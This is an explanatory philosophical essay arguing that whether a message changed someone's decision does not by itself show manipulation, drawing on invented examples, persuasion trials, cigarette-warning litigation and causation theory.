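# Why a changed decision does not by itself show manipulation

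## What does it mean to define manipulation by a changed decision?

Manipulation is influence over what people think, feel or do that is neither coercion nor honest persuasion, and the word usually implies moral criticism of how the influence works. Philosophers, lawmakers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers all use the word but have not agreed on a definition. A common idea in all three fields, and in everyday speech, is that manipulation gets people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made.

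For example, Ana has arranged to buy a used car on Saturday. On Friday evening her brother calls and they talk about the car. The next morning she tells the seller that she no longer wants it. She would have bought it if her brother had not called. According to the idea above, these facts are enough to show that he manipulated her, whatever he said on the phone.

### The test and its formula

Write m for a message, D(m) for the decision a person makes after receiving it, and D(0) for the decision the same person would have made without it, everything else being equal. The changed-decision test is then:

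m is manipulative if and only if D(m) ≠ D(0).

For Ana, D(m) is "don't buy" and D(0) is "buy", so the call counts as manipulative under this test. If she had bought the car anyway, the call would not have counted as manipulative, whatever her brother had told her.

The phrase "if and only if" makes a changed decision a sufficient condition for manipulation, so that any message that changes a decision involves manipulation, and also a necessary one, so that manipulation never occurs without a changed decision. A single convincing counterexample can refute either claim. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, call this way of checking a definition the method of cases. They also warn that manipulation may have no set of conditions that all its instances share, only clear central cases (the usual example is Iago's treatment of Othello) and many unclear ones.

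D(0) is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something been different. Philosophers have long tried to explain causation through such statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the basic form as "If event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred", and adds that decades of debate have cast doubt on every simple version. The test therefore equates manipulating people with causing them to decide differently.

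The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because Ana took the call and nobody saw what she would have done without it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Problem of causal inference* illustrates it with a patient named Joyce, who lives another four years on the standard treatment. Her doctors never learn that she would have died after one year if they had chosen the new surgery.

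Researchers get round the problem by comparing groups. They pick at random who receives the message, then subtract one share from the other:

effect = (share choosing the option with the message) − (share choosing it without).

*Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the evidence on how messages affect consumers, voters, donors and investors, describes an early example. In a study published in 1926, Gosnell gave 3,000 people a card reminding them to register to vote and gave no card to another 2,700. Of those who got the card, 42% registered, compared with 33% of those who didn't, an effect of 9 percentage points.

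This figure shows only the net change. It would be the same if the card had moved 9 people in every 100 towards registering and nobody away from it, or if it had moved 12 towards registering and 3 away from it. The share of people who decided differently because of the card is therefore at least as large as the effect, and even an effect of zero could result from many changed decisions that cancel out. The trial also doesn't identify which people the card moved.

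The raw difference also depends on how many people were open to being moved. DellaVigna and Gentzkow correct for this with what they call the persuasion rate:

f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0).

Here yT and yC are the shares who act in the treatment and control groups, eT and eC are the shares of each group who received the message, and y0 is the share who would have acted without the message. In Gosnell's case, about a third of people would have registered anyway, so the 9-point increase is divided by the remaining 67 points, and f is 13.4%. The correction can be large. If a mailing raises turnout by one percentage point, but only a tenth of the target group received it and 80% of them were going to vote anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

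### Coercion, deception, manipulation and persuasion

We have different words for the ways Ana's brother might have changed her decision. If he threatened to throw her out of the flat they share unless she gave up the car, he coerced her. If he invented a crash in the car's history, he deceived her. If he read her a mechanic's report on the gearbox, he used rational persuasion. If he sulked and went over everything he has done for her until she gave in, he guilt-tripped her. The opening list of ten tactics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) includes guilt trips, along with nagging, exaggeration and making people doubt their own judgement.

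Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, give working definitions along these lines:

- Coercion forcibly restricts the choices open to someone.
- Deception deliberately causes false beliefs.
- Manipulation deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason.
- Rational persuasion offers facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the person free to reflect on them.

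Sources draw the borders between the listed categories differently. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and manipulation as a subset of persuasion in a broad sense. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation and persuasion as overlapping, while the philosophical literature more often contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion. "Honest persuasion" is slightly broader than "rational persuasion". It covers influence through claims the speaker believes, reasons that bear on the choice, and feelings that fit the facts, so it can include the brother's real fear about bad brakes.

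In every version of the call, Ana decides not to buy a car she would otherwise have bought. The changed-decision test therefore gives the same result for the threat, the invented crash, the guilt trip and the mechanic's report.

### Who comes near the test

Some well-known descriptions of manipulation closely resemble the test. In *Manipulation in Politics*, the philosopher Robert Noggle (2021) opens by describing it as a way to make people do things they were "not initially inclined to do". Taken alone, that description would cover the mechanic's report. But Noggle offers it as a reason to class manipulation as a form of power. He later argues that whether redirecting people's choices is wrong depends on how it is done, since rational persuasion redirects them too.

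The link with power goes back to 1957, when the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in *The Concept of Power* that A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". He measured the amount of power as M = p1 − p2, where p1 is the probability that B does it if A acts and p2 is the probability if A does not. In his example, a student has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. Once Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. This is the same subtraction as in Gosnell's trial. Dahl meant the definition to capture what power, influence and control have in common, and Noggle notes that it includes physical force and rational persuasion as well as manipulation. Distinguishing manipulation from the others therefore requires some feature besides a changed decision.

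Writers who define manipulation generally include a condition beyond a changed decision. Noggle discusses a 1980 proposal by the political theorist Robert Goodin, who held that manipulation works against a person's "putative will", the decision the person would have made without the interference. This is the same as D(0), but Goodin also required deception. Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, defines manipulation as an intentional attempt to get someone to want, intend or do something other than what the manipulator takes that person's will to be, by methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. This definition does not strictly require D(m) and D(0) to differ, because an attempt can fail and a manipulator can be wrong about what the other person was going to do.

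Legal texts also combine a changed decision with at least one other condition. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), on unfair commercial practices, refers to a decision the consumer "would not have taken otherwise", but ties it to an impaired ability to make an informed choice. *Article 5* of the EU's AI Act uses nearly the same phrase for one of several conditions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that all of them must be met.

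Reports of experiments come closest to defining manipulation by a changed decision alone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define manipulation as influence without a person's full awareness or understanding, and acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to tell it from legitimate influence. Yet their table of "manipulation capabilities" consists largely of trials that measured how much people's opinions changed. In one, with 2,190 participants, conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, an effect that Bengio and colleagues call arguably beneficial. By contrast, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy". They explain in a footnote that they avoid "manipulative efficacy" because the change may come from persuasive as well as manipulative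 cues.

It is hard to show that anyone defines manipulation as a changed decision and nothing more. Several careful definitions include a changed decision as one component, but researchers can be tempted to treat it as sufficient when they need a name for the effect a trial has measured.

### Why the test is attractive

One good reason to consider defining manipulation by a changed decision is that the definition tests for causation. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody would credit him with any power over them, because they were going to keep right anyway. A policeman who sends traffic down a side street does change where people drive. Comparing D(m) with D(0) distinguishes the two cases, which a record of what was said and what followed would not.

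Researchers can also estimate the group version directly with randomised trials, without first settling any philosophical dispute. Two researchers who disagree about whether guilt appeals are ever fair can still agree that Gosnell's card raised registration by 9 points. Definitions based on reasons leave much more room for disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation points out that an account on which manipulation interferes with a person's response to reasons must specify the kind of reasons (objective, subjective, moral or prudential, among others), and that an account that allows some appeals to emotion must explain which ones.

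The question of intention matters most for software. Jongepier and Klenk report that philosophers almost always treat manipulation as intentional. They cite the philosopher Marcia Baron's example of an apology for having manipulated someone without meaning to or realising it, which strikes most people as odd. If manipulation requires intention and software has none, a chatbot can at most be the instrument of a person who intends to manipulate. A system that steered a million people towards a bad loan without anyone having planned it would then have manipulated no one. The changed-decision test avoids this result. D(m) and D(0) mean the same thing whether m comes from a brother, a billboard or a language model, so nobody has to work out what, if anything, the model intended.

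But leaving out intention also causes a problem. Dahl's measure M does not depend on what A intends, and he gives the example of a father who asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn. The son would otherwise have stayed home, but the request makes him go swimming. Dahl calls this negative power. Under the changed-decision test, the request would count as manipulation, although the father used no trick and got the opposite of what he asked for.

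A changed decision is a useful measure of influence. A trial that finds a difference between two groups shows that the message changed some recipients' decisions. To learn whether it did so by informing them, frightening them or wearing them down, a researcher has to look at the message and at how people responded to it.

### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

According to both the Stanford entry and Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a theory of manipulation has to explain which influences are manipulative (the identification question) and when and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). The changed-decision test addresses only the identification question, but people who rely on it often move from "this message changed what she did" to "this message wronged her" without noticing the shift.

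How we define manipulation limits what we can say about when it is wrong, and vice versa. The Stanford entry gives an example: if manipulation is every influence other than coercion and rational persuasion, and manipulation is always wrong, then rational persuasion is the only legitimate influence left, a conclusion few people would accept. If manipulation is instead defined by a changed decision, and is still always wrong, the conclusion is even harder to accept, because rational persuasion is then wrong too whenever it succeeds.

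One can defend the test by treating "manipulation" as a morally neutral word, which is a respectable position. Whitfield deliberately defines manipulation without moral judgement. Jongepier and Klenk describe an example from the philosopher Allen Wood, in which a politician silences a heckler through skilful manipulation instead of having guards drag him out, and perhaps deserves praise for it. Wood also observes that people explain what is wrong with social media by calling it manipulative. That would explain little if the word already meant "a bad kind of influence".

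On the neutral reading, Gosnell's reminder card manipulated at least roughly nine in every hundred people who received it, and sending it was not wrong. This reading is consistent, but it leaves out most of what people want the word to convey. If Ana asks whether her brother manipulated her, she probably wants to know whether she has a complaint against him, and to find out, she would need to go back over what he said.

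## Do honest arguments, accurate warnings and honest emotion change decisions too?

If changing someone's decision were enough to count as manipulation, nobody could honestly change another person's mind. The mechanic's report put Ana off the car without manipulating her. A defender of the test might answer that honest influence is usually weak, so a large effect is at least a good sign of something underhand. One way to check this is to compare different messages that have the same effect.

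### One hundred patients

The following example is invented. A hospital has treated 100 people for a kidney tumour and sends each of them an appointment for a follow-up scan. If nobody says anything more, 40 attend. If a doctor phones first, 60 attend, and they are the same 60 people whichever of these messages the doctor gives:

- **A sound argument from base rates** (how common something is among similar people). The doctor explains that the tumour comes back in about 10 of every 100 such patients, and that the scan usually finds it while surgeons can still remove it.
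- **An accurate warning.** The doctor says that a tumour that comes back unnoticed can spread and kill.
- **Sincere worry.** The doctor says she is worried, and she is, because she has seen people skip this scan and return too late.
- **An invented statistic.** The doctor says that half of those who skip the scan die within two years. She knows this is false.
- **A guilt trip.** The doctor says that the nurses gave up their weekends for this patient, and that staying away would be a poor way to thank them.

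Suppose also that no call deters anyone. Each message then changes the decisions of the same 20 patients. The effect is 60% − 40%, or 20 percentage points. The persuasion rate, which counts only the patients who could still be persuaded, is 20 out of 60, or about 33%. Under the changed-decision test, all five calls manipulated those 20 patients. Most of us would say that the doctor did nothing wrong in the first three calls but acted badly in the last two.

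More data would not help the test distinguish the five messages. Its only inputs are D(m) and D(0), and in this example neither value changes for any patient from one message to another, so any rule that uses only those inputs must give the same answer for all five. The messages differ in what the doctor said and whether it was true, but neither is an input to the test.

The size of the effect isn't a useful sign of manipulation either. Suppose only 5 patients had changed their decision because of the invented statistic, and 30 because of the base rates. This could easily happen if the patients were good at spotting made-up numbers. By the test, the true message would then have manipulated six times as many patients as the false one.

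### Influence by silence

A doctor can also change what patients do by leaving something out. Suppose the scan requires an injected dye that can harm people with weak kidneys, and the clinic earns a fee for every scan. The doctor gives the argument from base rates but doesn't mention the dye, and 60 patients come for the scan. Everything she said was true, but 15 of them would have asked for a different kind of scan if she had mentioned the dye.

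To apply the test to an omission, we have to decide what "without it" means. If the baseline is silence, leaving out the dye can never count as manipulation, because leaving it out is silence. Mentioning the dye can, however, because that would have changed 15 decisions. If the baseline is the full story, leaving out the dye changed the same 15 decisions and counts as manipulation, which seems right. The test has no rule for choosing between these baselines.

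The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes a similar problem with framing. It mentions evidence that more patients agree to surgery when they hear about a 90% survival rate than when they hear about a 10% fatality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. The surgeon has to put one of the figures first, and either order may change some patients' decisions. The entry also warns against concluding that any framing is therefore acceptable. A man on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, a surgeon who can't avoid framing the choice can still be at fault for picking the frame that gets more patients to choose surgery.

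Speaking up can even be a duty. According to the same entry, Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, that of trying too hard or in the wrong ways to influence others. She considers the opposite vice to be holding back helpful advice, or not trying to stop someone from driving home drunk. A doctor who used the changed-decision test as a guide to good conduct would tend towards this second vice, because the surest way to avoid changing patients' decisions is to withhold useful advice.

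No doctor can mention everything. An omission is open to criticism when the missing fact matters to the choice, the speaker knows it, and the listener could reasonably expect to hear it. In the example, the dye meets all three conditions for patients with weak kidneys, while the colour of the scanner meets none. EU consumer law has its own rules on misleading omissions.

### Information: patient decision aids

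Medicine has a lot of evidence on what happens when people receive honest information before they choose. A patient decision aid is a tool, such as a booklet or website, that explains the decision, gives evidence on the benefits and harms of each option, and helps people work out what matters to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024) is the latest edition of a review first published in 2003. According to its publisher, Cochrane, it covers 209 studies with 107,698 participants.

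The trials covered 71 decisions, including cancer screening, heart treatment and joint replacement. Jenkins reports in *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review* that patients who used the aids knew more and judged risks more accurately than those who received usual care. They also felt better informed, and the options they chose matched their values more clearly.

Of the findings, the better match bears most directly on choices. For the match to improve, some people must have chosen a different option, come to see more clearly what they wanted, or both. The improvement does not show which options patients chose more or less often, and there is no single direction in which a good aid should shift choices across 71 different decisions.

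The example of the 100 patients shows how a net figure can miss the benefit. Suppose the hospital sends a decision aid instead of phoning. Fifteen patients who would have attended out of habit learn that, at their age and in their state of health, they would refuse further surgery whatever the scan found, so they stay at home. Fifteen others who would have stayed at home learn that early detection could save them, so they attend. Attendance is still 40, and the measured effect is zero, yet thirty people have changed their decisions for reasons they would be glad to have heard. Under the test, the aid would count as having manipulated all thirty.

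According to Cochrane's plain-language summary, the review aimed to find out whether the aids are better than usual care for choosing an option that reflects what matters most to the patient. The 2017 edition, which covered 105 studies, had already made the qualities of the choice and of the decision process its primary outcomes, and behaviour a secondary one. The reviewers therefore do not judge the aids by how many people change their decisions. By their standard, a changed decision is good or bad depending on whether it suits the patient better than the old one would have.

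### Warnings: pictures on cigarette packs

Warnings, unlike decision aids, are usually meant to push people in one direction. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) reports a four-week trial with 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina. The smokers brought in their cigarettes each week, and staff stuck labels on the packs. One group got a text warning on the side of the pack, as American law already required. The other got a text warning with a picture of a harm caused by smoking, covering the top half of the front and back.

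During the four weeks, 40% of the smokers whose warnings had pictures tried to quit, compared with 34% of those whose warnings had text alone. An attempt meant stopping for at least a day in order to quit. By the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for a week. If the pictures discouraged nobody from trying, they led about one in eleven (6 out of 66) of the smokers who would not otherwise have tried to make an attempt. The smokers reported these results themselves, and four weeks is a short time, but random assignment makes it likely that the pictures caused the difference.

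The pictures increased fear and other negative feelings, and smokers who received them thought more about the harms of smoking and talked more about quitting. But their estimates of how likely smoking was to harm them were no higher than in the text group. People can know a risk and seldom think about it, and a reminder can give that risk the attention it deserves. The pictures could therefore have helped smokers decide even if they taught them nothing new. The Stanford entry, citing the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, makes the related point that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they give people no new information.

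Later evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* reports a three-month trial in San Diego with daily smokers who were not ready to quit. Their packs carried pictures already in use in Australia, including throat cancer and a gangrenous foot. The smokers thought more about quitting but did not quit more often or smoke less. By contrast, UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Review of multiple studies finds graphic cigarette pack warnings linked to reductions* (2016) describes a review of nearly three dozen international studies, in which smokers made more attempts to quit and smoked less after countries strengthened their pack warnings. Studies of national policies are closer to real life than a trial, but they make it harder to rule out other causes, such as a tax rise in the same year.

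Under the changed-decision test, similar pictures would count as manipulative for some smokers in the first trial and harmless for those in San Diego. That would be odd, because throat cancer is as real a risk for a smoker who is not ready to quit as for one who is. The smokers differed in how easily a warning could move them, which does not affect whether the warning was honest.

This problem would remain even in an experiment that came much closer to observing D(0). In *Waterpipe-specific pictorial health warning labels are effective in reducing subjective measures*, Shaukat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) had 100 young adults smoke a waterpipe in two 45-minute sessions, one with a pictorial warning on the device and one without. The warnings changed how people smoked and reduced their exposure to toxic substances. Each person served as their own comparison, although two sessions are never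 exactly alike. But checking whether the warning was accurate would still require medical evidence about waterpipes, because the difference between the sessions doesn't show it.

### Fear and fact in the American courts

American judges have argued for more than a decade about whether such pictures state facts or merely provoke feeling. In 2009 Congress ordered new text warnings for cigarette packs, with colour pictures showing the health effects of smoking. Tobacco companies sued, arguing that forcing them to spread the government's message violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Under a Supreme Court precedent called *Zauderer*, the government has wide freedom to make businesses disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". The judges therefore had to consider whether a frightening picture can be factual.

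The Fifth Circuit's *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company versus Food & Drug Administration* (2024) recounts the first two rulings, both from 2012. Tobacco companies had filed the first suit before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its rule with specific images, and the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld the picture requirement in general. It reasoned that facts can upset people and "even overwhelm reason" without becoming opinions. The D.C. Circuit then struck down the images the FDA had picked, which included diseased lungs, a dead body and a crying woman. It held that consumers could misread them and that they were "primarily intended to evoke an emotional response".

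Because the D.C. Circuit had found that the images were not purely factual, it applied a stricter standard, which required the FDA to show that its rule would directly advance its aim of reducing smoking. The judges found not "a shred of evidence" that it would. Brewer and colleagues quote this phrase to explain why behavioural evidence was needed. Proof that the pictures changed smokers' decisions would have helped the government's case, even though under the changed-decision test it would have shown that the government was manipulating smokers.

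The FDA tried again in 2020 with eleven new warnings. This time it said the rule's purpose was to promote public understanding, not to get people to quit. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that these warnings were factual and uncontroversial "despite the emotional impact the graphics may have". The judges compared the images to those in a medical textbook and noted that a medical illustrator had drawn them to show the diseases as patients typically experience them. They also pointed out that the Supreme Court had upheld mandatory disclosures about bankruptcy without discussing how upsetting bankruptcy is.

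The tobacco companies saw a direct conflict with the earlier case. R.J. Reynolds' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024), which asked the Supreme Court to review the case, calls the two sets of warnings "materially identical". The Fifth Circuit had distinguished them, reasoning that the new images are meant literally and that any feeling they arouse is incidental to the information. On November 25, 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Tobacco Control Laws, *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*), leaving the disagreement about emotion unresolved.

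Other objections, unrelated to fear, have since kept the pictures off the packs. A Texas judge postponed the rule in January 2025. The Fifth Circuit upheld the postponement in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company versus Food & Drug Administration* (2026) that August, because Congress had listed nine warnings and the FDA required eleven. A court in Georgia threw out the whole rule in 2025 because the FDA had not disclosed important data during the public consultation, and an appeal was still pending in August 2026.

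The Sixth and Fifth Circuits have the better argument on the general point. A true statement about cancer is likely to frighten people, but it is still true. The D.C. Circuit did have reason to worry about some of the images, though. A picture of a diseased lung shows what smoking can do, but a picture of a crying woman stirs emotion without showing the facts that would justify it, and viewers have to learn the connection to smoking from the text.

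The legal category of "factual" is also looser than honesty. The Fifth Circuit explained that "factual" does not mean "true" and that consequences with scientific support remain factual "even if exaggerated or non-modal" (not the most common ones). It considered accuracy separately, when it asked whether the warnings were uncontroversial. A warning can therefore count as factual while giving people a false idea of how common a harm is. The judges were deciding what the government may force companies to print, not whether a warning treats smokers fairly.

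### When is an emotional appeal honest?

An emotional appeal is honest if the speaker has the feeling, the facts warrant it, and its strength fits the stakes. Each condition rules out appeals that the other two would allow, and each has some support in the philosophical work that the Stanford entry surveys.

The demand for sincerity resembles a rule proposed by the political theorist Keith Dowding, whose ideal conditions for persuasion in a democracy prohibit appeals to emotions that the persuader does not share. A doctor who feels nothing but makes her voice tremble breaks this rule, even if the patient really is in danger. Her advice may be good, but the patient takes the tremble as evidence of how seriously an expert views the case, and that evidence is fake. A printed label has no feelings and doesn't appear to have any, so only the other two conditions matter for labels.

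An emotional appeal can be sincere but unwarranted, because people can worry about nothing. Noggle argued in 1996 that emotions should ideally fit the situation, and that manipulation tries to make people's emotions fall short of this ideal. Suppose the doctor has opened the wrong file and worries about a patient who never had a tumour. The facts don't warrant her worry, so her appeal is misplaced. We would probably call her careless rather than manipulative, since she believes what she says. The charge of manipulation is much easier to make if she notices the mistake and continues because the clinic needs the fee.

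An emotion can fit a situation and still be too strong. The stakes depend on both how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. Worry fits a one-in-ten chance that a dangerous tumour will return. If the chance were one in a million, a doctor who terrified the patient would have misled him about the size of the risk, even if she had quoted the number correctly. The Stanford entry's list of manipulative tactics includes a similar case, in which someone draws attention to something a person already fears and heightens the fear to change that person's mind.

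The conditions also help explain what is wrong with the guilt trip. Guilt is a fitting response to having wronged somebody, but a patient who misses a scan mainly puts himself at risk, and he did not ask the nurses to give up their weekends. The Stanford entry describes guilt trips as tricking people into inappropriate or excessive guilt. It also allows that making people feel guilty may not be manipulative when they plan to do something seriously immoral. If a drunk man is about to drive and a friend tells him he could kill a child on the way home, the guilt he feels is roughly proportionate.

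The bioethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a harder case. A doctor makes it clear that she will be upset with a patient if he refuses a drug. He isn't convinced that he needs it, but he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with her, so he agrees. Her feeling may be real. But while the worried doctor's feeling directs the patient's attention to his own health, the threat of displeasure gives him a new reason not to refuse, one that the doctor herself creates. The three conditions therefore don't rule out every misuse of a real feeling. One could say that the facts don't warrant this doctor's annoyance, because the decision is the patient's to make, but even a doctor with good reason to be annoyed could use her annoyance to pressure a patient.

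### Informing and distorting

Honest influence informs a decision, while manipulation distorts it. Most people who complain of being made to decide differently probably mean that their decision was distorted, and they aren't thinking of a doctor who gives accurate figures. They could therefore object that these examples miss the point. But this objection replaces the test instead of defending it, because it identifies manipulation by whether a decision was distorted, not by whether it changed.

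Suppose we add the reply to the rule, so that a message is manipulative if and only if it distorts the person's thinking and thereby changes the decision. The new rule classifies the five phone calls sensibly. The invented statistic gives patients a false belief about their chances, and the guilt trip leads them to give weight to a debt they don't owe. The other three calls do neither. But all five calls changed the same 20 decisions, so the clause about changed decisions doesn't help separate the honest calls from the dishonest ones.

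The two parts of the new rule also apply to different people. All 100 patients hear the doctor's invented statistic. Twenty change their plans, 40 would have come anyway, and 40 still stay at home, perhaps more frightened than before. If they all believe her, the false figure distorts the thinking of all 100, but a count of changed decisions includes only 20.

Distortion can affect what people believe, how strongly they feel or what they attend to, and to identify it we need some idea of what their beliefs, feelings or attention would be without it. This is easy for the invented statistic, because there is a true figure to compare it with. It is harder for the cigarette pictures, which made smokers think more about harms without raising their estimates of the risk. To decide whether the pictures informed smokers or distorted their thinking, a researcher would have to know how accurate those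 estimates were and how much thought the harms deserve. The six-point rise in quit attempts is compatible with either answer.

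## Can people be manipulated without deciding differently?

The changed-decision test also makes a changed decision necessary for manipulation. To refute this, we need cases in which D(m) and D(0) are the same but someone was still clearly manipulated.

### Attempts that fail

Suppose Ana's brother phones and lies to her that the car she plans to buy has been in a crash. Ana looks up the records, finds no crash, and buys the car as planned. Her decision with the call, D(m), and her decision without it, D(0), are both "buy", so under the test he did not manipulate her. If she had believed him and cancelled, the same lie would have counted as manipulation. The result therefore depends on whether Ana checks his claim, although she has reason to be angry with him either way.

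Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, avoids this result by defining manipulative action as an attempt to lead someone astray. In one of his examples, Satan tempts Christ by reminding him that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Christ refuses in the Gospel story, but Noggle still counts the temptation as manipulative. He compares manipulation with lying. People lie when they assert something they don't believe, whether or not anyone believes them.

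Noggle also wants people to be able to tell when they are acting manipulatively, because it makes little sense to forbid something they can't recognise themselves doing. Defining manipulation by the attempt meets this requirement more easily than defining it by a changed decision. Ana's brother knows on Friday that he is lying, but he won't learn what she does until Saturday, and he may never learn what she would have done if he hadn't called.

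*Manipulation*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how the firm Cambridge Analytica used people's online behaviour to build psychological profiles of them, and thought it could then affect their political choices. If a changed decision is the test for manipulation, whether the firm manipulated anyone depends entirely on whether it changed votes. Changed votes matter for judging how much damage the firm did, but people can object to what it was trying to do without first proving that it worked.

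### Decisions that would have been the same anyway

Sometimes a lie deceives someone without changing their decision. Suppose that on Friday afternoon Ana gets an insurance quote she can't afford and decides to cancel the purchase. Her brother, who doesn't know this, phones to tell her about the invented crash. She believes him and cancels on Saturday, as she would have done anyway. He deceived her to control what she did, and she did what he wanted, but her decision is "don't buy" both with the lie, D(m), and without it, D(0).

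The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes a case in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to keep her to her decision. The entry suggests that Irving may be justified overall, though it would have been better to find another way to help. Under the changed-decision test, whether Irving manipulated Tonya would depend on how strong the temptation was. He would have manipulated her if she would otherwise have given in, but not if she would have held out on her own, even if his tactic and her response to it were the same in both cases.

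*Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (Renzo 2021) discusses a case with higher stakes. Al dislikes Clint, so he gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. Bianca attacks Clint to save innocent people. Renzo grants that she might have made the same mistake without Al, for instance because of odd lighting in the building. He argues that Al still wronged her by misleading her, and that if someone must be harmed to protect Clint, it should therefore be Al.

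Compensation can still depend on what the person would have done without the manipulation. Renzo says that someone who manipulates another person into buying a needlessly expensive insurance policy owes them the extra cost. If the buyer would have chosen the same policy anyway, there may be little or no extra cost to repay, but they can still complain about being manipulated.

Some political tactics change no decisions. Noggle's survey of manipulation in politics gives the example of gerrymandering, in which a party redraws electoral districts so that the same votes produce a different winner. This is weaker evidence against the test than Ana's case, because a defender of the test can say the party manipulated the election, not the voters.

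### Two manipulators

The test also gives strange results when more than one person is trying to manipulate someone. Suppose Ana has no insurance problem and would have bought the car if everyone had left her alone. Her brother phones on Friday with the invented crash, and she decides to cancel. Her cousin, who also wants her to give up the car, planned to tell her the same lie on Saturday, but only if she still meant to buy it. Since she doesn't, he says nothing.

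D(0) is what Ana would have done without the brother's call. Her cousin would have lied to her at breakfast, and she would have cancelled. D(m) and D(0) are therefore both "don't buy", so under the test the brother did not manipulate her. The cousin did not manipulate her either, because he never told the lie. According to the test, then, nobody manipulated Ana, even though she gave up the car because of a lie.

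Philosophers call this preemption, in which one cause produces the effect before a backup can. In overdetermination, by contrast, two causes operate together and either would have been enough. If the brother and the cousin each send Ana a forged crash report at the same moment, and she reads both before cancelling, she would still have cancelled had only one of them sent a report. Under the test, neither man manipulated her, although she would have bought the car if both had kept quiet.

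A defender could treat the two forged reports as a single message, since together they changed the decision. This works when both men lie. But in the breakfast case, the defender would have to combine the brother's call with a lie the cousin only planned to tell, and it would be odd to say that the two manipulated Ana together.

These problems come from the theory of causation the test relies on. Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* uses the example of Suzy, who shatters a bottle with a rock. Billy throws a rock just after her, and his would have hit the bottle if hers had missed. The bottle would therefore have shattered without her throw, but most people would still say that Suzy broke it.

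According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on counterfactual theories of causation, doubts about preemption led David Lewis to make fairly radical changes to the best-known of these theories. Hitchcock (2007) judged that none of the many attempts to solve preemption and overdetermination was entirely satisfactory. Andreas and Guenther (2022) take a different approach: roughly, they set aside the information about whether the effect happened and ask whether it follows once the cause is in place. On this approach, the brother's lie can count as a cause of Ana's decision even with the cousin waiting. But a better theory of causation would only help us identify more reliably who caused the decision. That would not by itself show manipulation, because a mechanic can also cause a decision by giving an honest report.

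Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, used a similar backup to argue against the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In a typical example, Black wants Jones to commit a theft and has a device that will make him decide to do it if he shows any sign of deciding not to. Jones commits the theft for his own reasons, and the device never switches on. He could not have done otherwise, but the device did nothing to bring about the theft, so he seems fully responsible for it. By the same reasoning, the cousin's unused lie does not excuse the brother, because it had no part in what happened to Ana.

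One objection to Frankfurt's cases, discussed in the course notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, is that Jones keeps a small alternative, since he could still have shown the sign that triggers the device. Frankfurt answers that such a sign is not yet a decision and has no moral weight of its own. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, objects that the cases are incoherent, because nothing can cause people to perform an action that they cannot avoid performing. Neither objection affects the example of the two manipulators, because the cousin only needs Ana to believe him and doesn't need a device that makes it impossible for her to buy the car.

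### The right choice for a bad reason

Manipulation can also give a person a bad reason for the best decision, even one she would have made anyway. Suppose the car's gearbox really is failing, and Ana would have cancelled after reading the mechanic's report on Saturday morning. On Friday, her brother phones and tells her about the invented crash, so she cancels at once and never opens the report.

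Renzo's account covers cases like this. On his view, manipulators intentionally lead people either to do what they have reason not to do, or to do what they have reason to do but for the wrong reasons. In his example, someone persuades a colleague to support anti-discrimination policies just to impress the boss. The colleague has good reasons to support the policies but isn't acting on them. Renzo draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz's distinction between merely conforming with reasons, which means doing what they favour, and complying with them, which also means being moved by them.

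Some of these cases may not be manipulation. If the boss really will be impressed, the colleague has some reason to act, even if it isn't the best one. Much would depend on whether the persuader hid the better reasons or merely mentioned the one most likely to work. Ana's case is more clearly manipulation, because her brother knows the crash never happened.

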